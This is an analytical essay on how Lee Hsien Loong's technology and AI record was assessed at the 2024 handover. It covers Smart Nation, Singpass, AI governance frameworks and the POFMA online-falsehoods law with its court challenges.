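# How Lee Hsien Loong's record on technology and AI was judged when he stepped down in 2024

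## The 2024 handover and what commentators chose to assess

Lee Hsien Loong, born in 1952, was prime minister of Singapore from August 2004 to 15 May 2024. He is the elder son of Lee Kuan Yew, the country's first prime minister. For almost all of his premiership he led the People's Action Party (PAP), which has governed Singapore since 1959. *Mr LEE Hsien Loong*, an official biography from the Prime Minister's Office, lists a degree in mathematics and a diploma in computer science from Cambridge, an army career, which he ended as a brigadier-general, and a seat in Parliament from 1984.

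On 15 April 2024 Lee announced that he would step down a month later in favour of Lawrence Wong, his deputy and finance minister. Heijmans (2024), reporting for Bloomberg, described the succession as long planned, but it had been delayed. Seow (2024), in *PM Lee is stepping down after 20 years*, recalled that Lee had once hoped to leave by 70, that his first intended successor, Heng Swee Keat, withdrew in April 2021, and that Wong was chosen only a year later. Wong took the oath on the evening of 15 May. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that Lee joined the new cabinet as senior minister, an advisory post, at the same ceremony. He also stayed on as the PAP's secretary-general until December.

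Lee was giving up one office and keeping two others, with a general election due by November 2025. This matters for reading the handover commentary, meaning the profiles, tributes, news analyses and essays on him that appeared between the announcement and the end of May.

### The technology record in 2024

Most of what Lee's governments did about digital technology falls in the second half of his time in office:

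- **2014:** Lee launched Smart Nation, a national programme for using digital technology in government, the economy and daily life.
- **2016:** The government set up the Government Technology Agency (GovTech), which builds and runs digital public services.
- **2019:** Parliament passed the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA), which lets ministers order corrections to, or removal of, online statements they find false.
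- **2019 and 2023:** The government published its first and second national AI strategies.
- **2020:** The government released TraceTogether, a Covid-19 contact-tracing app whose data the police turned out to be able to obtain.
- **2021:** Parliament passed the Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act (FICA), which gives the government powers over online campaigns and political actors with links to foreign interests.

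### Who was judging, and what they had at stake

The PAP had the most to gain from a good verdict, because Wong was going to ask voters for continuity and Lee's record had to look sound and transferable. Petir's *8 key takeaways from PM Lee's interviews with local media* (2024), published on the party's site, opened with the message that the party's commitment to Singapore had not changed. A tribute in the party's magazine a few weeks later, *Lee Hsien Loong*, credited him with high-tech investments that made Singapore a "global tech hub", but did not mention Smart Nation or AI. It also reported that the economy grew from S$194 billion to over S$600 billion, a steeper rise than the broadcaster CNA's figures of S$228 billion to S$532 billion. The party's figures appear to include inflation.

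CNA and The Straits Times are close to the state. The state investment company Temasek owns CNA's parent, Mediacorp, and the publisher of The Straits Times takes government funding. Both newsrooms would also have to keep working with Wong's government, which included Lee. In *Handing over Singapore in good order*, CNA's assessment of 12 May, Koh (2024) took the title from a phrase of Lee's and agreed with it in the second paragraph. Apart from three analysts, Koh quoted only grassroots volunteers from Lee's constituency and former PAP members of parliament. Tan (2024), in *20 years as Singapore’s Prime Minister*, led a much longer special report in The Straits Times on 20 April. It is also warm, but it covers Lee's election setbacks, the corruption case against one of his ministers and his quarrel with his siblings.

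Foreign news organisations had no stake in the succession and could be blunter, but other influences shaped their coverage. Bloomberg writes for investors, who want to know about growth, property and trade. An Agence France-Presse profile, which The Star published in Malaysia as *Scion PM modernised Singapore* (2024), mentioned both success in an era of "cutting-edge tech" and the muzzling of the media in its opening sentence. It then discussed Lee's readiness to use defamation law, which gave foreign reporters, too, a reason to be careful.

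Independent Singaporean writers were the most exposed to Singapore's laws on online falsehoods (POFMA) and foreign interference (FICA). Sudhir Vadaketh runs Jom, a small news magazine published in Singapore and subject to both laws. Donald Low, an academic who writes about Singapore's governance, has some distance because he works at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Both reached an international audience mainly as experts quoted in other people's articles, where reporters chose which of their opinions to print.

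### What they measured

Koh's assessment is a good example of a general verdict on Lee. Besides GDP, it reports that median monthly income rose from S$2,326 to S$5,197. The Gini coefficient after taxes and transfers, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), fell from 0.42 to 0.37. The stock of public housing grew from 878,000 flats to 1,126,000, and the rail network doubled from 128 to 259 kilometres. Koh also counted childcare centres, airport passengers and shipping containers. The assessment does not mention Smart Nation, AI or the laws on online speech. The closest it comes to a digital topic is a volunteer's remark that Lee used Facebook to find out what people were feeling.

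Bloomberg's *Singapore Prime Minister Lee's Scorecard* (2024) has a different readership but much the same gap, with no figures on anything digital. It reports that assets under management rose more than eightfold to S$4.9 trillion, the population grew by 42%, and prices of public flats rose 138%. It also gives a figure for women's share of board appointments.

The format of both pieces may be part of the explanation. They compare 2004 with the latest available year, which favours whatever Singapore was already measuring in 2004. A programme that began in 2014 or a strategy from 2019 has no 2004 figure for comparison.

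The pieces without columns of figures are similar. Seow's list of milestones, which the privately run news site Mothership published on the day of the announcement, has one sentence on Smart Nation, crediting the programme with a fitness challenge, plans for electronic payments and smarter public housing. Low's judgement appeared in a report carried by the Ghanaian site MyJoyOnline, almost certainly a copy of Tessa Wong's BBC article, which Google News listed on 14 May under the headline "Lee Hsien Loong: End of era". Low said that Lee's main legacy was "the way he supercharged the economy", but that this caused unhappiness over inequality, foreigners, jobs and congestion in the first half of his tenure. In the same report, Vadaketh criticised the government's failure to prepare for high immigration. The reporter noted in half a sentence that freedom of speech "remains tightly restricted"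 and did not mention the online laws.

The Diplomat's *End of An Era in Singapore* (2024) leads with the economy, as the other assessments do, but it also mentions POFMA and FICA. It describes them as "additional tools to punish dissent" that the PAP gave itself after losing votes in the 2020 election. That order of events fits only FICA. Parliament passed POFMA the year before the election, so the result cannot have been the motive for it.

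These five pieces, from CNA, Bloomberg, Mothership, the BBC and The Diplomat, all discuss the pandemic, but none mentions TraceTogether, GovTech or artificial intelligence.

The Straits Times special also covers Lee's record on technology, mostly in passing. Tan gives POFMA a short paragraph, directly after Lee's boast to the BBC in 2015 that Singapore had no "great wall of the internet". A companion profile by Chua Mui Hoong retells the 2018 cyberattack on the healthcare group SingHealth, in which hackers took the personal data of 1.5 million patients and targeted Lee's own medication records. Lee responded that the country could not go back to paper. Chua uses the story to illustrate Lee's sense of duty, since he had declined to keep his own records on paper when everyone else's were going digital. She treats the security of the state's databases as background, though it is arguably the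 larger subject.

The official biography looks odd against all this. In it, the Prime Minister's Office singles out two initiatives that Lee launched as prime minister: SkillsFuture, the adult training scheme, and Smart Nation.

### Lee's own account

Lee himself said little more about technology. In *PM Lee Hsien Loong at May Day Rally 2024*, Lee (2024) gave what he called his last major speech as prime minister, a long survey of what his governments had achieved. He discussed the colours of the railway map, the average time hospitals take to treat a heart attack after arrival (within 50 minutes, against an international standard of 90), and a waterway in the new town of Punggol that he recommended for wedding photographs. On AI he said "we are keeping up with dramatic breakthroughs", and later he included machine learning engineers in a list of new occupations. He did not name Smart Nation,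 a national programme that he had launched himself and that was supposed to change daily life. His audience was the trade union congress, which would explain some of the emphasis on wages and flats but hardly explains this omission.

He also gave farewell interviews to local journalists on 26 and 28 April, which were released on 10 May. The Prime Minister's Office's *PM Lee Hsien Loong's Interview with Local Media* (2024) is a four-part edited transcript of the English conversation. In it, no interviewer asks about Smart Nation or AI. Lee never mentions Smart Nation by name, but he brings up AI twice.

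AI first came up in the interviews in a discussion of older workers. Lee described how banks had retrained their tellers after cash machines arrived, often as customer service officers who appear on screen when a customer has trouble with a machine. He said AI would now affect those jobs too, and the next face on the screen might be "synthetic". The government would work hard to make sure that the people replaced had something else to do, he said, and he pointed to a S$4,000 training grant for everyone aged 40 and above. He also discussed the digital economy agreements that Singapore had signed with Britain, with Australia, and jointly with New Zealand and Chile, which set rules on matters such as data storage and e-commerce. He presented them as a way to keep trade rules alive while the World Trade Organization was stuck. This claim about trade is about as close as Lee came in the interviews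 to claiming an achievement in technology policy.

AI came up again when a Straits Times journalist asked about FICA. Lee answered that foreign attempts to sway Singaporeans were not new, and recalled "black operations" in newspapers in the 1960s and 1970s. But the internet and social media had since brought them "in our bedroom", he said, and AI made it "so much easier to generate stuff and to persuade people or mislead people" (Prime Minister's Office transcript). Mothership (2024) devoted a good part of its report on the interview to these remarks, alongside relations with China.

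Two other passages concern the internet. In the part on foreign policy, the Prime Minister's Office records him as observing that videos and memes now tie foreign affairs to opinion at home. In the part on politics, he complained that online abuse deters people from standing for office because their families object. He said the government had not found "an entirely good solution yet" to the "false and vicious stuff" online. Parliament had passed POFMA five years earlier, but he was discussing how to recruit candidates and did not mention the act, so it would be a stretch to read the remark as a verdict on it. Still, the remark is more modest than his critics or admirers might have expected.

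Lee made his frankest remarks in a Mandarin interview, which the Prime Minister's Office published as *PM Lee Hsien Loong's Interview with Local Media (Mandarin)* (2024). When a journalist asked whether he would spend his own training grant, he said perhaps on a course in photography or AI. He said he understood in principle how computers work and what AI is, but did not understand at all how advanced systems get from those basic principles to abilities nobody had imagined, and the explanations he had read had not helped. Asked what he would like to build after such a course, he chose a system to draft ministers' speeches and their replies to the press. He said this work takes political sense and a grasp of the subject, and that ChatGPT could not do it yet.

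### The 2026 book, and how to read the silence

Articles written to a deadline are a poor guide to considered opinion, but a slower assessment is now available. The Institute of Policy Studies' *New Book Examines Lee Hsien Loong's Two Decades as Prime Minister* (2026) announced *Lee Hsien Loong and Singapore*, a collection of 23 essays. "This is not a tribute volume," said its lead editor, Gillian Koh. Six chapters deal with the economy, eight with foreign policy, five with social policy and four with politics and society. Two of the last group concern the media and the internet, Carol Soon's on finding balance in regulating online media and Cherian George's on the tightening of media regulation. Judging by their titles, none of the chapters is about digital government or AI.

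Chapter titles are weak evidence of what the chapters cover. The publisher's description, reproduced by Epigram Bookshop, lists AI and the digital economy among the disruptions Singapore had to adapt to, and a chapter on economic restructuring could easily discuss Smart Nation at length. Still, healthcare, education and urban development each have their own chapter.

The book is also less independent of the 2024 commentary than the two-year gap suggests. Gillian Koh was one of the analysts whom both CNA and The Straits Times quoted on Lee's legacy. Her co-editor, Chua, wrote the profile with the SingHealth story. Low made the same argument about growth and its drawbacks to the BBC and in Nikkei Asia, and The Diplomat then quoted it from Nikkei Asia. A fairly small group, mostly specialists in politics, economics or social policy, supplied a good share of the judgements, so their agreement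 about what counted should carry less weight than the number of articles suggests.

The silence is decent evidence that editors and the experts they called did not consider technology one of the main things Lee would leave behind. Lee did not present it that way in his speech either. The silence does not show whether the digital programmes worked. Political commentators may overlook a service because people use it every day without trouble, or because it achieved little.

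Fear of the law, another possible explanation, does not fit the pattern well, although a writer based in Singapore could plausibly feel it. Commentators who were afraid should have avoided POFMA and FICA and felt free to discuss parking apps and electronic payments, but the two laws drew more comment.

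## The favourable view: a capable state and a leader who understood technology

The most specific praise for Lee's handling of technology came from Josephine Teo, then minister for communications and information. Petir's *Passing on to our children a better Singapore* (2024) reprinted her Facebook tribute two days after Lee announced his departure. She described a 2023 meeting between Lee and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Lee wanted to know how generative AI, the kind that produces text and code, could make software developers more productive. Altman decided that "the best way to explain it was to show him", and the conversation ended with a demonstration.

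Teo wrote that Lee's grasp of mathematics, economics, science and technology often surprised visitors. She also argued that the government's professional teams benefited from a leader who took an interest in their work and understood its difficulties. Her argument is as much about management as intellect, since engineers do better work for someone who can judge whether a problem is really hard. In a second story from her tribute, which Mothership (2024) summarised, Lee asked her for Venn diagrams showing the effect of different eligibility rules for an income supplement for poorer old people.

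The PAP's tribute of 23 April, *Lee Hsien Loong*, credited his "knowledge and interest in maths, science and technology" with helping to transform the economy and putting Singapore on course to be a "smart" city. It recalled that he had been Senior Wrangler, the top mathematics student of his year at Cambridge. His interest was real. In 2015 he published the code of a program he had written to solve Sudoku puzzles.

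The Straits Times put more weight on Lee's temperament. In *Keeping Singapore special*, the main profile in the newspaper's *The Lee Hsien Loong Years*, Tan (2024) called "far-sighted pragmatism" a hallmark of his premiership and quoted what he told Parliament in 2018: "The Government is not ideological. We are pragmatic." A grassroots leader whom Koh interviewed also called Lee "not ideological", meaning that he listened to others before giving his own opinion.

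Together these points make a serious argument. A government without a doctrine to defend can try a tool and drop it if it fails, and a prime minister who can question engineers is harder to fool about which tools are failing. Lee (2019) made the second point himself in a speech, *PM Lee Hsien Loong at the Smart Nation Summit Week*, arguing that leaders need enough feel for technology to know "what is real, what is snake oil, what is buzzword". Singapore also has state capacity, meaning its government can carry out what it decides to do, so digital programmes ought to work better there than in most places.

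The people making the argument were not neutral, and some of their evidence is not about technology. Teo was responsible for Smart Nation in 2024, so praise for Lee's technical judgement reflected well on her own ministry. Mothership's round-up summarises tributes from fourteen ministers, and only its summary of hers mentions technology. Tan's example of pragmatism is the decision to allow casinos. When Lee (2018) told Parliament that the government would "try anything which works", he was talking about social mobility. His next examples were a universal basic income, which he called unproven, and the national exam at the end of primary school. A passage on financial technology in the same speech is more relevant, because in it he credited the industry's growth to the right rules, encouragement, openness and a "light-touch" approach. But the description of Lee as a pragmatist was not based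 on his record on technology, which has to be checked separately.

### How Smart Nation was run and paid for

Smart Nation got going slowly, by Lee's own account. In February 2017, a little over two years after the launch, he conceded to technology founders at an event held by the venture capital firm Sequoia that "for all our pushing" the country was not moving as fast as it should (Lee, 2017, *Dialogue with PM Lee Hsien Loong at Camp Sequoia*). He wanted a network joining up the state's sensors and cameras, a proper digital identity and a good system of electronic payments, and had none of them. He said the ministers had made "a great step forward" when the colleague who collected money for their weekly lunch asked for cheques instead of cash.

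In *Time for government agencies to be citizen-centric in Singapore’s smart nation push*, published on the technology site Techgoondu, Siew (2017) called this "a rare admission". It also supports Teo's portrait of Lee better than her own anecdote does, because it shows that he knew which parts were missing and could explain why they mattered. He told the founders that he reported missing links on government websites, and that he would like to pay the public for finding faults, as the computer scientist Donald Knuth does with his code. Reporting the links himself shows that he was engaged, though it may not be a good sign that a prime minister had to do it.

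A reorganisation followed within a month. Until then, a directorate in the finance ministry, a department in the communications ministry and a programme office under Lee had shared the planning. The Prime Minister's Office's *Formation of The Smart Nation and Digital Government Group* (2017) announced that their staff would merge into one office under the prime minister from 1 May. GovTech would also move under the Prime Minister's Office to carry out the new office's plans, and the two would form the Smart Nation and Digital Government Group (SNDGG). The Straits Times' *GovTech and two technology planning units to come under PMO* (2017) reported that Lee defended the change by saying that getting things done takes "the right degree of centralisation".

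Lee left oversight of the new group to a committee of ministers chaired by Teo Chee Hean, a deputy prime minister. Vivian Balakrishnan was the minister in charge of Smart Nation, Janil Puthucheary was responsible for GovTech, and Ng Chee Khern, a senior civil servant from the defence ministry, led the staff.

The S$2.4 billion often described as the government's Smart Nation funding for the 2017 financial year was the projected value of all the information technology contracts it would put out to tender that year. The figure comes from a GovTech press release, *Government to Partner Industry to Spark Innovation and Build Capabilities* (2017), now on the website of the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI). It was lower than the previous year's projection of S$2.82 billion, which appeared in *Government and industry to build a Smart Nation together*, from the Infocomm Media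 Development Authority (IMDA), which develops and regulates the sector. For 2024, the year of the handover, GovTech's *FY24* announced more than S$3 billion. These sums show that the government buys a lot of technology every year, but they do not measure what Smart Nation cost.

Official accounts of progress soon became more confident. In March 2018 the Prime Minister's Office's *Smart Nation on Track for Digital Transformation* (2018) described the main national projects as "on time, on target". In his 2019 speech, however, Lee said that government services could be much better, and that they fell short partly because Singapore had computerised so early. Agencies were running old systems, patched for years, that they now had to rebuild without switching them off. "We’ve plucked all the low-hanging fruit," he told the same conference, according to Information Age's *Prime Minister Lee Hsien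 Loong looking to the digital future*.

### One service: Singpass

Singpass, the national digital identity, is the best case for the favourable view, because Lee complained about it in public and it then improved in the ways he had asked. It began in 2003, the year before he took office, as a single username and password for government websites. In 2017 he told the founders at the Sequoia event that it "really does not do all the things we need it to do". It did not work with private companies or even with all public hospitals, and people could not use it to sign documents. He said that Estonia had a system that did these things and that there was no reason Singapore should not.

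GovTech released a Singpass app in October 2018. Techgoondu's *Overhauled and expanded, Singpass now critical to online and offline services* (2021) judged that this "really changed the game", because people could log in with a fingerprint on their phone, without a password or a separate security device. The site credited the improvement to the creation of GovTech and its move to the Prime Minister's Office, which it thought had got other agencies to cooperate. The timing is consistent with this, since the app came out about seventeen months after the move, but it is hard for outsiders to tell how willing other agencies were to cooperate.

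The larger change was in sharing data. Someone applying for a bank account, for example, can use a Singpass service called Myinfo to fill in the form:

1. The applicant logs in with Singpass and sees which personal details the bank is asking for.
2. If the applicant consents, Myinfo copies those details from government records into the form.
3. The applicant receives a notification that the bank has drawn the data, and the system keeps a record.

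The bank gets details that the government has already checked, and the customer has less to type. According to MDDI's *Singpass Singapore's National Digital Identity (Factsheet)* (2022), Myinfo cut the time taken to complete applications by up to 80%, and businesses reported approval rates up to 15% higher. Singpass also lets people sign documents electronically or prove who they are with a face scan, which the system compares with their government photograph.

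Use of Singpass grew quickly. Smart Nation's *Factsheet SingPass National Digital Identity*, from about 2021, reported 4 million users and 170 million transactions a year across 1,400 services. By March 2022, according to MDDI's factsheet, Singpass had 4.5 million users, or 97% of citizens and permanent residents aged 15 and above, and 350 million transactions across 2,000 services. More than 150 private services, including those of banks and insurers, accepted Singpass as a login.

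The pandemic probably accounts for part of that growth. In Computer Weekly's *Inside Singapore’s national digital identity journey*, GovTech's director for digital identity, Dominic Chan, attributed a surge in use to Covid-19 check-ins and vaccination certificates. The 97% is also a weaker sign of approval than it looks, because people need Singpass to deal with the state online. Chan said there had been no argument about privacy because people saw the benefit at once, although the dispute over police access to TraceTogether data suggests that public trust had limits. Still, Lee had named specific faults in 2017, and five years later GovTech had fixed most of them, a record in public software that few heads of government can match.

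### What the rankings show

The PAP eventually listed Smart Nation among Lee's achievements. *Making this red dot even shinier*, the party's one-page summary of his legacy, published in June 2024, lists Smart Nation under social policy. It cites Singapore's fifth place in the Global Innovation Index and its position as the top Asian city in the Smart City Index. The first index measures innovation across a whole economy, and the second relies heavily on residents' opinions of their city.

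The United Nations' survey of digital government, which now appears every two years, is closer to the subject. It combines scores for online services, telecommunications and education. Singapore's rank has moved around a good deal:

| Survey | Singapore's rank | Point in Lee's career |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 12th | The year before he took office |
| 2008 | 23rd | Fourth year as prime minister |
| 2014 | 3rd | A few months before the Smart Nation launch |
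| 2018 | 7th | After the 2017 reorganisation |
| 2022 | 12th | Last survey of his term |
| 2024 | 3rd | Published four months after he left |

The rankings make it hard to credit Smart Nation, because Singapore reached third place before the programme existed and slipped while it was running. In the last ranking available when Lee stepped down, Singapore held the same position as in 2003. The 2024 result is much better and mostly reflects work done under him, but admirers writing in April and May could not have known it.

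A rank depends on what other countries do, so Singapore's could fall while its own services improved, and the Singpass figures suggest this happened. The survey gives decent support to the claim that Singapore has been among the leading digital governments for two decades, but very little to the claim that Lee's programme raised its rank.

### AI: plans and voluntary rules

The first national AI strategy, released in November 2019, set out five projects in which the state would use AI itself or organise its use: freight planning, municipal services, the management of chronic disease, education and border clearance. Companies were involved mainly as partners. The second strategy, released in December 2023, replaced these projects with fifteen actions in areas such as computing power, research and skills, and aimed to raise the number of AI practitioners to 15,000. Neither strategy placed legal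 duties on companies.

The rules for companies were voluntary as well. The government published its Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019 and revised it a year later. The framework recommends that companies make particular people responsible for their AI systems, decide how far a human should be involved in each kind of automated decision, manage the quality of their data and models, and tell customers how they use AI. The level of human involvement depends on the likely harm. A shop's product recommendations can run without supervision, but a person should make the final choice when a decision could seriously hurt someone.

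AI Verify, which followed in 2022, is a software toolkit that companies can use to check themselves against such principles. A company tests its own model, for example to see whether error rates differ between groups of people, answers a list of questions about its processes, and receives a report that it can show to customers. The toolkit sets no pass mark, and a clean report does not guarantee that a system is safe or unbiased. The first version could not test generative AI, which became the main concern within months.

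Singapore issued guidance on AI instead of passing a general law. An IMDA official told CNBC in June 2023 that Singapore was not looking at regulating AI at that point, and wanted to learn from companies how they were using it before deciding whether to do more. Existing laws, such as the one on personal data, already applied to AI. Lee had praised the same approach in finance, where the regulator let firms try out new products under relaxed rules. Singapore also had a commercial reason to hold off, since a small country that wants foreign technology companies to invest has little to gain from being the first to regulate them.

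All this fits the portrait of a pragmatist fairly well. But a pragmatist keeps what works, and a voluntary code produces little evidence of whether it works. It leads to no inspections or fines, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the framework changed a company's behaviour. The government also preferred guidance only in some areas. In 2019, the year of the first framework, Parliament gave ministers binding powers over online falsehoods.

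### Whose achievement was it?

Even where the results are good, it is hard to say how much credit Lee deserves. Singpass was older than his premiership. Singapore's electronic system for trade documents, which Lee described in 2019 as the first in the world, dates from the late 1980s. Smart Nation also had a predecessor in Intelligent Nation 2015, a ten-year technology plan that the government began preparing in 2005. Lee was already prime minister by then, so the plan is evidence that the effort began before 2014, but not a reason to give him less credit.

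Other people ran the programmes. Balakrishnan was in charge of Smart Nation until 2021, when Teo took over, and GovTech's engineers built the services. Heng Swee Keat, then Lee's expected successor, launched the first AI strategy, and Lawrence Wong launched the second on 4 December 2023, five months before becoming prime minister. The 2023 strategy could equally count as the end of Lee's record or the start of Wong's.

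Lee would probably not have objected. In the 2018 speech he said that no Singaporean prime minister had governed alone, and described himself and his two predecessors as first among equals, with the emphasis on "equals". He also recalled that his father had felt like a conductor taking the applause for his orchestra.

Some decisions can be traced to Lee himself, however. He launched Smart Nation, brought the technology agencies into his own office when progress was slow, and kept complaining in public about his own government's services. A prime minister without his background could have done the first two, but such public complaints are less common, and the details of those about Singpass suggest that his technical knowledge made some difference. The complaints do not support the PAP's much bigger claim that this knowledge helped to transform the economy.

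### What Wong's government kept and changed

One of Lee's main organisational decisions, to run the Smart Nation group from the Prime Minister's Office, did not last until the handover. SNDGG announced that the communications ministry would take over the group from 23 October 2023. This need not mean that centralisation had failed, because agencies that already cooperate may no longer need an arrangement that forces them to. Under Wong, the ministry took its present name, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, in July 2024.

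Wong relaunched the programme as Smart Nation 2.0 in October 2024. Its three goals were trust, growth and community, with AI as an integral part, according to *GI reflects*, a 2025 retrospective by Thian and Roy Choudhury for the trade publication GovInsider. Lee's version had begun with sensors, payments and digital identity. By 2024 most of that existed, and the new emphasis on trust responded to problems that had come with it, such as scams and cyberattacks. The admiring retrospective describes a public sector that went from laggard to leader in ten years, though Singapore had ranked third in the 2014 UN survey. GovTech's *Annual Report 2024/2025* puts the share of government transactions completed digitally at 99%.

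On AI, Wong's government has mostly relied on guidance. It published a framework for generative AI two weeks after the handover and another in January 2026 for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Parliament has passed laws on narrower problems, including an October 2024 ban on deepfakes of election candidates. In his February 2026 budget, Wong announced a National AI Council with himself as chair. This puts the prime minister back in charge of AI policy less than three years after Smart Nation left the Prime Minister's Office.

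Wong trained as an economist and is not known as a programmer, so his premiership is a useful test of the favourable view. So far the digital programmes have continued without an obvious loss of quality. If that continues, it will be evidence that the state is capable and that the prime minister's own understanding of technology matters less than Teo and the PAP suggested.

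## The critical view: control of online speech

Lee's critics in the weeks around the handover mostly accepted that he had made Singapore richer, but they objected to how his government treated people who disagreed with it. The Agence France-Presse profile in The Star credited him with modernising the economy but said he had continued his father's policy of stifling dissent. It noted that Lee sued people who suggested corruption or nepotism in the government, and that the police could break up a one-person protest as an illegal assembly. The profile did not mention any online law.

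A report in India's Deccan Herald, probably syndicated from The New York Times, dealt more directly with technology. It said critics believed the government had "weaponized" POFMA, its law on online falsehoods. Joel Tan, a playwright and podcaster, complained that nobody could know in advance which remark would get them into trouble. The report gave no example of the law being used.

*Lee Hsien Loong's mixed legacy*, an essay in the magazine Jom, made the most ambitious argument. It acknowledged that real GDP per head had doubled to US$88,000, and that on such economic figures Lee might rank among the world's top leaders of the past two decades. But it argued that the room for academic freedom and dissent appeared to be shrinking, "hampering the generation of new ideas". This argument makes free speech a concern even for readers who care only about growth, but it is hard to test. Singapore's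 fifth place in the Global Innovation Index, which the PAP likes to cite, does not fit it well, though the index is a poor guide to whether a historian or a journalist feels free to publish.

The Deccan Herald described expression as tightly controlled, "if less so than before", while Jom thought the space for it was shrinking. Which view is right depends partly on whether one looks at the law or at what Singaporeans say online.

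### How POFMA works

Parliament passed POFMA in May 2019, after a committee of ten MPs held eight days of hearings on online falsehoods. The law took effect that October. Goh (2024), in *Govt to continue studying if levers beyond Pofma are needed*, a Straits Times review of the law's first five years, recalled Lee telling a 2023 conference that the name had become a verb: "I can Pofma you."

Under the text in Singapore Statutes Online's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation* (2019), an order takes these steps:

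1. A minister, from any ministry, concludes that someone has communicated a false statement of fact in Singapore. A statement counts as false if it is "false or misleading", in whole or in part, on its own or in context.
2. The minister must also believe that an order is in the public interest. The act's examples include security, public health, relations with other countries, elections, ill will between groups, and public confidence in the government.
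3. The minister instructs the POFMA Office, which issues the order. The recipient must comply by the deadline and pay any costs, even if they honestly believed the statement.
4. A recipient who objects applies to the same minister to change or cancel the order.
5. If the minister refuses, the recipient can appeal to the High Court. The order normally stays in force in the meantime.

The court can set aside a correction direction, the most common kind of order, if the recipient did not communicate the statement, if the statement is true or is not a statement of fact, or if compliance is technically impossible. It cannot do so on the ground that the minister misjudged the public interest. The Ministry of Law's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act FAQ* notes that judicial review is also available, but there a court considers whether the minister acted lawfully, not whether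 the order was a good idea. Courts therefore have much more power to check a minister's judgment of what is false than of what needs correcting. This matters most when the stated reason is public confidence in the government, because the minister may be defending their own ministry. The Ministry of Law responds that institutions have to earn trust, but that falsehoods should not be allowed to erode it.

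An individual who ignores a correction direction faces a fine of up to S$20,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A platform that ignores an order can be fined up to S$1 million, plus a further amount for each day it fails to comply. Even when no order has been issued, the act makes it a crime to spread a falsehood that is likely to cause one of the listed harms, if the person knows or has reason to believe it is false. The maximum prison term is five years, or ten if the offender used bots or fake accounts to spread the falsehood faster.

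By 1 July 2026 ministers had used the act in 92 cases, according to the POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026). Many cases involved several orders:

| Measure | What it does | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Correction direction | The author must display a government notice with the statement | 146 |
| Targeted correction direction | A platform must show the notice to users who see the statement | 39 |
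| General correction direction | Platforms or news organisations must carry a correction for all their users | 5 |
| Stop communication direction | The author must take the statement down | 0 |
| Disabling direction | A platform must block the statement in Singapore | 0 |
| Declared online location | A site or page with repeated falsehoods must carry a warning and may not earn money | 27 |
| Access blocking order | Internet providers must block a site, for example after its owner ignores a direction | 5 |
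| Access disabling order | A platform must block a declared page that breaks the rules | 3 |

In almost seven years, no minister has used POFMA to order an author to delete a statement, which is the best evidence for the law's defenders. Government spokespeople told Goh that a correction direction leaves the falsehood online beside a link to the facts, so that a discerning reader can compare them. The law ministry also says POFMA's powers are narrower than those the government already had, which let it remove any online material in the public interest with no statutory appeal.

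Both points are accurate, but neither fully answers the objection. The author must publish the government's verdict on their own work or risk prison, and the text stays online only if they comply. The government also kept its older powers after 2019, so the new act added to them.

### The Singapore Democratic Party's challenge

The first full test of the law in the country's highest court concerned employment statistics. The Singapore Democratic Party (SDP), a small opposition party, wanted tighter limits on foreign professionals. In June 2019 it published an article referring to "a rising proportion of Singapore PMETs [professionals, managers, executives and technicians] getting retrenched", or made redundant. The party linked to the article in two Facebook posts later that year, the second with a graphic in which "local PMET employment" fell as foreign employment rose.

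On 14 December the manpower minister, Josephine Teo, who later praised Lee's grasp of technology, had three correction directions issued to the party. It had until four o'clock the next afternoon to put up notices stating that redundancies among local PMETs were not rising and that their employment was increasing. The party complied, then asked Teo on 3 January to cancel the orders. She refused on 6 January, and the party went to court on 8 January. The High Court dismissed the case in February 2020. The party appealed, together with The Online Citizen, a news site that was challenging an order over a story about executions.

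In *The Online Citizen Pte Ltd v Attorney-General* (2021), the Singapore Court of Appeal based its decision largely on how ordinary readers would have understood the statements at issue. On redundancies, the SDP argued that the minister had ignored the word "proportion", and said it had drawn on a Straits Times article headlined "PMETs make up rising share of retrenched locals". But the party never stated in its own article what the proportion was a proportion of, and the judges decided that many readers would have thought the number of redundancies was rising. Official figures for 2015 to 2018, which the party did not dispute, showed that the number had fallen, and the orders stood.

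The SDP won on the graphic. The minister had read "local" to mean citizens and permanent residents, as her ministry's statistics do. The judges noted that the post referred repeatedly to Singaporeans and never to permanent residents, so readers would have taken "local" to mean only citizens. Because the party had not made the statement the minister attributed to it, the court set aside that half of the third order. It did not need to decide whether employment among citizens had fallen.

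The judges also ruled that, in later challenges, an order can stand if just one of several reasonable readings of a text is false, according to the summary in Singapore Courts' *Deconstructing the legal contours of POFMA*. In defamation law, by contrast, a court normally picks a single correct meaning. A writer may therefore have to post the notice under POFMA even if they meant something true and some readers understood it that way.

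Two High Court judges had disagreed about who bears the burden of proof. One had placed it on the minister, partly because the government has far more information than the people it corrects. The Court of Appeal placed it on the recipient of the correction, reasoning that the law presumes officials act properly and that people could otherwise bring baseless challenges. It also held that POFMA was constitutional, because someone who posts a correction notice can keep the original text up and say that they disagree.

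The ruling partly supported the critics. The attorney-general had argued that a false statement counts as a falsehood before any court finds it to be one. Mothership (2021) reported that Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon found it "untenable" to treat a statement as false because a minister had identified it as such. The government is right that courts can overturn orders, but the SDP waited almost 22 months for its partial victory, and the orders were in force through the general election of July 2020. The government then issued a new correction direction to replace the part the court had overturned.

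Few others have tried to have a direction cancelled. Goh found that recipients had applied 14 times by June 2024. Ministers agreed once, after the Australia-based East Asia Forum had taken down the article and its author had apologised. Eight of the other thirteen applicants went to court, where six lost, one withdrew and the SDP won in part. The figures could mean that ministers choose their cases carefully or that most recipients see little point in appealing.

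### Who received the orders

Goh's review covered all 163 orders up to June 2024. Covid-19 was the most common subject, with 44 orders, followed by the 2023 controversy over two ministers' rental of state-owned bungalows on Ridout Road, with 11, and a claim that the government planned for a population of 10 million, with 10. Three recipients received more than a third of the orders: Alex Tan, who ran several anti-government pages, with 27; The Online Citizen and its successor site, with 21; and Kenneth Jeyaretnam, an opposition party leader, with 12.

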